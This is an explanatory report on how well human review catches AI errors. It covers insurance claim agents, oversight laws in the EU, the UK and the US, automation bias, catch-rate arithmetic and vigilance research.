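# Human Review as a Safeguard Against AI Errors: Evidence, Training and Accountability

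## What human review of AI is and why organisations rely on it

Human review of AI means that a person examines what an AI system has produced or proposes to do, and can accept, change or reject it. Insurers, hospitals and public authorities use it as a safeguard against AI mistakes, and often as the main one. One example is how the insurer Allianz handles householders' claims in Australia for refrigerated food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Since July 2025, it has used Project Nemo, a system of seven AI agents. AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little direction between steps.

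Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a sample customer, Laura, who loses power for 20 hours in Adelaide and claims 250 Australian dollars for spoiled food. One AI agent plans the work and another guards the data. Others check that her policy covers spoiled food, that a storm hit her area and that nothing points to fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises these decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after Laura submits it.

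The claims professional here is the reviewer, the person whose job is to check the AI's output, whatever their job title. Allianz is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its work. The provider is whoever built the system, and one company can be both deployer and provider. Human oversight is broader than human review. It covers every arrangement by which people monitor an AI system and can intervene, including those in which nobody looks at individual cases.

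### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Laura's claim has a person in the loop, because the AI only makes a recommendation and someone must approve the payment before it is made. Allianz works the same way with Insurance Copilot, a tool for motor and property claims. The claims handler is responsible for verifying the information and making the final decision.

When a person is "on the loop", the AI acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. DPEX Network's *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* gives the example of a logistics agent that picks delivery routes while an operations manager looks out for exceptions, and recommends the arrangement for medium-risk work with clear bounds and reversible results. Allianz uses a similar arrangement for pet insurance in Germany. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software processed 49.7% of those claims from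 start to finish in 2025 and sent the cases it was uncertain about to staff. If people see only the cases a system marks as uncertain, they miss its confident mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

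People over the loop set limits before the system runs and audit its results afterwards. At Allianz, managers use a dashboard to compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims and spot deviations early. They review the system's overall record, in which Laura's claim is one of many.

Writers use these labels differently. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's data protection commission, PDPC, uses "human-over-the-loop" for a supervisory role that is closer to "on the loop" as defined here. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that some people also use "human in the loop" to mean supervising a model's training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of oversight instead of loops. Real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together and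 leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

### Review as a control

In security and risk management, a control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) issues internal control standards for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) describes control activities as actions that managers establish to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Controls give reasonable but not absolute assurance, and GAO lists human error as one reason.

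GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone then corrects the problem. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-effective.

The claims professional at Allianz decides before any money is paid, so the review is a preventive control over payments, while the managers' dashboard is a detective control. But the AI's mistake is already in the summary, and the review stops a bad payment only if the reviewer notices the mistake. A software rule that blocks any payment above 500 dollars doesn't depend on anyone noticing. GAO rates automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones partly because they are less open to human error. A human reviewer added to an AI system is a manual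 control and has the weaknesses of one.

Guidance for companies still gives human reviewers a large role. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations, commissioned Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026) to apply its widely used control framework to generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, and to match the amount of human checking to the risk. A commentary on the guidance by UWCISA (2026) goes further and calls the human reviewer the control itself. Emett and colleagues instead list human review beside four other approaches: testing the AI on prepared cases, comparing several models' answers, monitoring outputs statistically, and bringing in an independent third party. The right combination depends on the risk, the system and the other controls in place.

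Emett and colleagues also distinguish between relying on an AI's output and checking it independently. If an AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, a manager who approves the posting based only on the AI's output is relying on the AI, while a manager who redoes the matching, for all items or for a sample, has independent evidence. They make this distinction for financial reporting, but it also applies to Laura's claim. A claims professional could rely on the audit agent's summary for the facts about the storm or check them against the weather record, and the file would show the same approval either way.

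### Why organisations want a person there

Allianz says it relies on human review for sound governance, trust, fairness and empathy, which are quite different purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, identifies nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision, from correcting errors to protecting the dignity of the person affected. For most organisations, the reasons come down to five, apart from the laws that sometimes require a reviewer.

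No one can test an AI system on every input it will meet. Crootof and colleagues point out that a program's possible states multiply far faster than its size, so testers can only sample them, and that training data contain many common cases and few rare ones. They also describe AI as brittle, failing when the task changes slightly. That description fits the systems of 2023 better than today's, but the argument does not depend on it. Emett and colleagues observe that generative AI can be confidently wrong, and that a vendor's update can change its behaviour after the deployer has finished testing. A human reviewer sees the actual output, including cases of a kind the tests missed.

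A person may also know things about the case that never reached the system. Crootof and colleagues point to tacit knowledge, which people cannot readily write down as code, and to the ability to see when to make an exception to a rule. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare applicant whose hardship appears in no document. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, goes further and considers automated systems inadequate for decisions that involve ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences, as in the justice system. A claim for spoiled food seldom raises such questions, but a claims officer who lives in Adelaide may well know that one side of a suburb lost power and the other did not.

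The case for human approval beforehand is strongest when an action cannot be undone. Allianz can ask Laura to return a mistaken payment, but a company cannot recall a confidential file from everyone who has downloaded it. A detective control would find that error too late to correct it. The EDPS regards the moment before an output takes effect as the one when oversight can matter most. In a January 2026 framework for AI agents, Singapore's government similarly asked organisations to limit the agents' powers and ensure human accountability at critical points (Human Resources Online, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, 2026).

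People affected by a decision often want a human involved in making it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a survey of psychological research for general readers, reports strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a person takes part. They expect a person to consider their individual circumstances and show empathy. They also think a person is easier to persuade and can explain the decision.

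Finally, organisations rely on human review because someone has to answer for the result. Allianz places ultimate responsibility for Nemo's payouts on a claims professional. Azhari (2025), a lawyer for a security software company, also writes in *Human Oversight Is the Missing Link in GenAI Trust* that final accountability rests with people, and presents human review as a safety net. Whether the reviewer, the employer or the provider should take the blame is a separate dispute.

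Review can make up for untested cases, missing context and irreversible acts only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. The wish for a human decision and the need for someone to be answerable don't depend on this. Laura can dispute a decision, lodge a complaint and ask the claims officer for an explanation, even if the officer never catches an AI error. So a deployer can have good reasons to keep a reviewer without evidence that the reviewer makes the system safer. In-Mind warns that patients may trust an AI diagnosis more because a doctor has approved it, even though the approval has made it no more accurate. A reviewer who cannot change the decision is of little use even for appeals. Verfassungsblog (2025) asks whether a human's mere presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic.

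The purpose of the review also determines who should do it. IAPP advises choosing someone who knows the subject matter if the aim is accuracy, and someone who knows the rules if the aim is legal compliance. For minor tasks, such as a chatbot that helps people find a form, IAPP sees no gain in constant review, because a user who lands on the wrong page can try again.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

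A reviewer can err by accepting wrong AI outputs (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct ones (under-reliance). Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Under-reliance raises the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes.

A reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate both matter. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 of the errors and misses 20. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 38 new errors, for a total of 58, compared with 50 for the AI alone. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-rejection rate.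 At an error rate of 5%, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false-rejection rate. This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are, and a deployer may accept a few needless rejections to prevent one disastrous action.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. According to the EDPS, a decision becomes automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if that person formally has the final say. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used an algorithm called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. That alone does not prove automation bias, since an officer who checks every score carefully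 will also agree with the correct ones. Distinguishing automation bias from careful checking requires knowing what officers did when the score was wrong.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe. When the reviewer's task is to find errors, they say, the error must be detectable, the reviewer must be capable of identifying it, and the available intervention must work. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and is based on earlier studies and argument. They tried it on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control, to see whether it helped people plan oversight, but did not measure whether it reduced errors. It is most useful as a list of ways a review can fail.

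Suppose the weather agent has matched Laura's claim to a storm that missed her suburb. Whether the reviewer can detect the error depends on what the summary shows. If it shows only "weather event confirmed", even the most diligent reviewer will approve the payment. If it shows the place and time of the storm next to Laura's address, the reviewer can see the mismatch. Gaube and colleagues call this information availability, and it depends mostly on how the designers built the system.

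The reviewer must then spot the mismatch and understand what it means. This takes time and knowledge of both the policy and how the agents tend to fail. Time is short after a storm, when thousands of similar claims arrive together. Allianz trains its staff to interpret and challenge AI recommendations. Gaube and colleagues also include motivation among the things a reviewer needs, and mention productivity targets that reward fast acceptance. It is also difficult to stay alert through a long run of correct summaries.

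On paper, human reviewers at Allianz can intervene effectively, because Nemo cannot pay without a human decision and potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. In practice, reviewers need the authority to disagree with the system and the willingness to use it. The EDPS notes that people hold back from overriding a system for fear that it will turn out to have been right. If approval takes one click and a correction takes a written justification, many reviewers will approve. Refusing Laura's payment also does not fix the weather agent, which may go on misplacing the same storm in the next hundred claims. To prevent that, the reviewer has to report the pattern to someone who can repair the agent or switch it off.

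## What laws and standards require of the reviewer

Laws and standards cover several of the conditions for effective oversight, such as the reviewer's competence, authority and time. They place duties on the organisations that build or use the AI, and very rarely on the reviewer. Some provisions are binding and others are only recommendations. The main European duties on human oversight do not apply until December 2027 or later. None of the texts discussed here sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch, and the one that comes closest to measuring that share is a voluntary checklist.

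### Duties and recommendations in a security standard

In December 2025 ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI systems. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, describes the voluntary UK government code from which it grew. A European standard is itself voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. An organisation that wants to claim conformity has to meet every applicable provision containing the word "shall", while "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses both words for matters that affect the reviewer:

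| Provision | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | shall | Include AI security in the cyber security training programme, and review and update it regularly |
| 5.1.1-1.1 | shall | Fit AI security training to staff members' roles and responsibilities |
| 5.1.4-1 | should | Build in and maintain capabilities that enable human oversight |
| 5.1.4-2 | should | Make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for |
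| 5.1.4-3 | shall | Where human oversight is a risk control, design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures to reduce the risk through it |

Training is mandatory, but it concerns security. ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025), a guide to the earlier version of these provisions, suggests that staff who work with a chatbot learn about invented answers, over-reliance, data protection and other subjects. For a fraud detection system, the topics it suggests are all attacks, such as tampering with the training data. Its advice on fitting training to roles names engineers, security chiefs, risk officers and IT operations staff, but not the person who checks the outputs. A claims officer could therefore complete a course that satisfies the standard without learning how to recognise a wrong payout.

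Provision 5.1.4-3 is more demanding, and it applies to any organisation that counts human review among its protections. If Allianz followed the standard, it would have to verify the technical measures that support the claims professional, for example by checking that the screen shows the storm's location and that a refusal stops the payment. The provision does not mention testing whether the professional notices a misplaced storm. It could be read to require such a test, since a measure "to reduce the risk" is arguably unverified until a test that includes the reviewer shows that the risk falls, but the wording does not compel that reading. ETSI's guide leaves how to verify conformity to another document, TS 104 216, which Wired-Gov described as still in development when it reported on the new standard.

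### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its main human oversight duties only to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and assessing students. Annex I lists EU product laws, which extend the high-risk category to AI used in products such as medical devices and lifts. Laura's claim would fall outside both lists even in Europe, because the only insurance use in Annex III is assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover. An employer whose recruiters review an AI ranking of applicants is a better example of where these duties apply.

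Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The recruiters must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the ranking, and to stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue for less where the risk is lower.

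Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring the provider to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. That is a modest target, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept a bad ranking. A provider might claim that a warning in the manual is enough. A regulator could answer that Article 14 begins by requiring effective oversight, and that a warning nobody acts on does not provide it. The trials of training address how much training helps.

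For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a watchlist, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them catches 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, a false match gets past both in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so together they catch 84%. But the Act does not require them to use separate evidence, and if they make the same mistakes, perhaps because both are looking at the same blurred image, together they still catch only 60%. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 4% of them, again independently, the pair rejects nearly 8%.

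The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can have grave consequences, such as a wrongful arrest.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This wording comes from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An employer who gave the job to an assistant with no power to depart from the ranking would breach this requirement. The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer who finds that the system may present a serious risk must suspend it and inform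 the provider and the authorities. This partly addresses the problem of the weather agent that keeps misplacing the same storm, since somebody has to pass the warning on.

Article 26 does not define "necessary". It sets no number of training hours and no maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer that allows ten minutes per applicant and one that allows ten seconds could therefore both believe they comply, though the second would have trouble explaining what support it had given its recruiters.

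#### What changed in Article 4

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (The Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The original wording required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff (reproduced by DATUREX).

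The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording in July 2026. Providers and deployers now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the new text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators explained that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. The new article also requires the Commission and the member states to support companies' efforts, and the Commission to publish practical examples.

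The old duty already required effort rather than a guaranteed result, and the amendment removed the "sufficient level" at which that effort had to aim. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome and that, in practice, companies should document their training but need not certify each person's competence. The amending regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so the stricter Article 26 duty still covers reviewers of high-risk systems.

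#### When the duties apply

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and its weaker version since 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the recruitment tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products.

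Many systems will be exempt even after the high-risk rules start to apply. If a provider lawfully put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2028 and owe no duties under Article 26 if the provider first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

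The 2026 regulation also ended Article 14's direct application to machinery and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 14 duties where product law already gives equal protection.

### When a nominal reviewer does not count

European data protection law distinguishes real human review from nominal review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

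Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that fabricated human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a score without influencing the result, the decision is still treated as solely automated.

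In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a case in which a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned that applicants would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

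The Court looked at how much the score determined the outcome, so a human signature on the refusal was not decisive. It did not say what share of refusals makes reliance "strong", and the judgment concerns a score that passes from one company to another. Its reasoning could extend to a reviewer inside a single organisation, but a high rate of agreement would be poor evidence of reliance there, as it was for the Durham police officers who used HART.

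The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also loosened the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now take most significant decisions this way if they inform the person and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore faces fewer legal restrictions than before if it admits that its reviewer has no meaningful involvement.

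The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit, calls for reviewers with suitable qualifications, adequate training and a manageable caseload. They should be independent and able to influence senior decisions. The organisation should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and should have a way to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. According to the toolkit, reviews are not meaningful when they are affected by automation bias or when people cannot interpret the AI's outputs. These are the regulator's expectations and carry less force than the statute. The toolkit still refers to the old Article 22, although it notes that the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

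### Rules in the United States

The US has no general federal law on human review of AI. For the government's own systems, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place. They must test such a system before use, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train and assess its operators, ensure suitable human oversight and accountability, and offer those affected a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer may waive individual practices in writing. The memorandum lets agencies decide how to assess operators, which could include testing how many errors they catch.

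California has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement in automated decisions. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which the state approved in September 2025, apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already do this have until 1 January 2027 to comply, which includes notifying people and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who only reads the AI's ranking and clicks "accept" does not meet this definition.

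California's test covers what the reviewer knows, does and has the authority to decide, which a job title alone doesn't show. But a recruiter who analyses every ranking and misses most of the mistakes would still meet it.

### The case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies. Some prohibited decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them wrongly assume people can judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. The research Green reviewed suggested that people mostly cannot. They followed bad advice and overrode good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output did not reliably help.

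If that is right, the mandates do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. The public gets a false sense of security, and blame for errors shifts from the people who chose the system to the official who operates it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on judges' discretion to justify letting them consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and the defendant could not inspect how it worked. The court's conditions included that the score not determine the sentence and that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits.

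Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it.

The argument is partly empirical and partly political. The empirical part depends on how well people catch errors in a given task, so a result about judges and risk scores may not apply to a claims officer checking a weather record. The political part depends less on new evidence. Even if reviewers corrected every wrong score, it would still be an open question whether the state should use risk scores to help sentence people.

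Defenders of oversight can reply that the rules have improved since Green collected them. Article 26 requires reviewers to have competence, authority and support, and the ETSI standard requires verification of the technical measures. Article 14 treats oversight as a protection particularly against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider cannot use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. The EDPS has called many common assumptions about human monitoring overly optimistic. In its follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), it warns EU institutions against using oversight to make up for a flawed system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the institution should not deploy it before dealing with the risks.

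This reply answers part of the political objection but much less of the empirical one. Green claims that people with authority and training often fail to catch errors, so a rule that requires authority and training assumes what is in dispute. Only evidence of what reviewers catch can answer that claim.

### Does any text require a measured catch rate?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified a biometric match, but the Act does not require a record of how often those people were right. Article 9, on risk management, requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, and a strict regulator could insist that these tests cover the system together with its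 reviewer. But the article refers to testing the AI system, and a provider could reasonably read it as applying only to the software.

The ICO expects organisations to document target accuracy rates, sample sizes and tolerances for error. Those targets apply to the AI's outputs, and human reviewers measure whether the AI meets them. The ICO also suggests testing the reviewers through "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives them deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Its toolkit lists this under "options to consider" rather than among the steps the ICO expects.

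The EDPS checklist goes furthest. It proposes performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate, and regular reports on them to management. It also proposes regularly inserting artificial anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, provided the exercise doesn't harm their work or the people affected. Staff would sometimes make decisions without the AI's help, so the institution could see whether their own judgement had weakened. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. It sets no pass mark, and the EDPS states that it is not designed as a formal compliance test.

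The ICO and the EDPS also recommend tracking overrides, which are much easier to count than caught errors. But the count can be misleading. The reviewer in the earlier example overrode the AI in 68 of 1,000 cases, which looks like active supervision, yet left more errors than the AI alone would have made.

Regulators have a practical reason not to demand a catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in so many different settings. By a rough calculation, an organisation needs about 92 AI errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the organisation needs about 1,840 reviewed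 cases, each with a right answer that someone has independently established. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the number rises to about 18,400.

Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs, reduce that cost considerably. The organisation knows the right answer in advance and can insert as many errors as it needs over several months. The result depends on how realistic the seeds are, because a reviewer may spot a crude planted error and still miss the subtle ones the AI makes. Too many seeds would also lead reviewers to expect more errors than usual, making them more alert during the test than in ordinary work.

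## Why a mostly correct system is hard to check

The share of AI errors a reviewer catches depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. When errors become rare, reviewers have less reason to look for them and are more likely to overlook them. Their mistaken corrections can also start to outnumber their useful ones, even if their attention never slips.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Let *p* be the AI's error rate, *h* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. Suppose the decision has only two possible answers, such as pay or refuse, and every rejection reverses the AI's answer. Two kinds of error remain after review. The AI errors that the reviewer misses make up *p*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and the correct answers that the reviewer reverses make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

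*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In 1,000 cases with *p* = 2%, *h* = 60% and *f* = 5%, the AI makes 20 errors. The reviewer catches 12 of them and misses 8, but also reverses 5% of the 980 correct answers, which adds 49 new errors. The total is 57, almost three times as many as the AI would have made alone. With an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer cuts the errors from 200 to 120.

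| AI error rate | AI errors in 1,000 cases | Errors missed | Correct answers reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

The error rate after review is below *p* only when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*f*, the condition given earlier. This means *h*/*f* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 4 to 1 at an error rate of 20% and 49 to 1 at 2%. The required ratio rises as the AI improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. This reviewer's ratio of *h* to *f* is 12 to 1, so review helps only while the AI is wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases.

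*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives an equivalent rule: review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases reviewed. In the 2% example, the reviewer's final answers are right 94.3% of the time and the AI's 98%. The ratio of the share of errors caught to the share of correct answers disputed can be even lower in practice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings.

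In the 2% example, the reviewer prevents 12 AI errors and causes 49 new errors, so review is still worthwhile if an AI error does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken reversal. Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for data that software reads from financial documents: review an item only if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the error rate that remains after review, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss from an error. If a review costs 2 dollars and leaves 1% of items wrong, and an error costs 100 dollars, the threshold is 97%. If an error costs 10,000 dollars, the threshold is almost 99%. An organisation that sets one confidence threshold for all its cases will therefore review too many cases where errors cost little and too few where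 they cost a lot.

The result changes considerably if a second person carefully checks each rejection. Allianz does something similar when it sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. In the 2% example, the first reviewer rejects 61 answers, 12 of them wrong and 49 right. If the second reviewer is always right, only the 8 missed errors remain, and the false rejections take up time but do no other harm. If the second reviewer is right 90% of the time, about 14 errors remain. The second reviewer has to be right about 80% of the time for the procedure to leave fewer errors than the AI alone. Their job is easier in one respect, since one in five of the cases they see contains an error, compared with one in fifty for the first reviewer. But they never see the errors that the first reviewer approved, so they can't correct them.

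### Ironies of automation

The arithmetic assumes a constant catch rate, but there are reasons to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as machines improve. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives several, drawn from process plants and aircraft flight decks. One is that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

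A computer may take more factors into account than a person can, apply more exact criteria and work faster. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Yet if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor test of which results to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. One remedy was to have the computer work by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

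Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, so the most successful systems, which seldom need them, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and industrial examples, and the operators she described had to respond to a live process. A person reviewing AI text or code can usually stop, reread it, look up a source or run a test. Checking an answer can also be much easier than producing it. For example, a claims officer can compare a storm's location with Laura's address without knowing how to match thousands of claims to weather data. Bainbridge's argument applies more strongly to a long legal analysis that a reviewer could confirm only by repeating the research.

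### Attention during long monitoring

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. His clock test had people watch a pointer move in steps around a dial and report the occasional double step. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

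Mackworth found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for much more than half an hour, and that automatic alarms must do it instead. Making operators keep a log would not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer could tick a box beside each AI output without noticing what it contains.

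The clock test differs from document review in important ways, since its signals vanished in an instant and the watcher had nothing to do between them, while a reviewer reads text that stays on the screen and makes a decision about each case. An experiment by Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016), which Klein and Feltmate describe, is somewhat closer to reading. Participants watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. They grew more reluctant to respond as the session went on, but they were reading single words and did not have to follow an argument or a program.

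Researchers also disagree about the cause. People may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, demand more evidence before they report one, or stop paying attention for a while. Klein and Feltmate think several causes act together and urge caution in applying laboratory results to real work. The half-hour figure is therefore a weak basis for setting the length of a review shift. The finding that exhortation fails is more useful, since a manager's reminders to stay alert may achieve almost nothing.

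American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that 34% of 230 US bank professionals surveyed chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, more than chose any other answer. The survey shows concern among bankers, but it is weak evidence of how many errors their reviewers miss.

### Why people miss rare errors

Rarity itself makes people miss things, even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had participants look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner on images without a tool when tools were rare.

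Expertise does not remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, HealthManagement's summary of a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that expert readers missed 30% of cancers when the mammograms were part of their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

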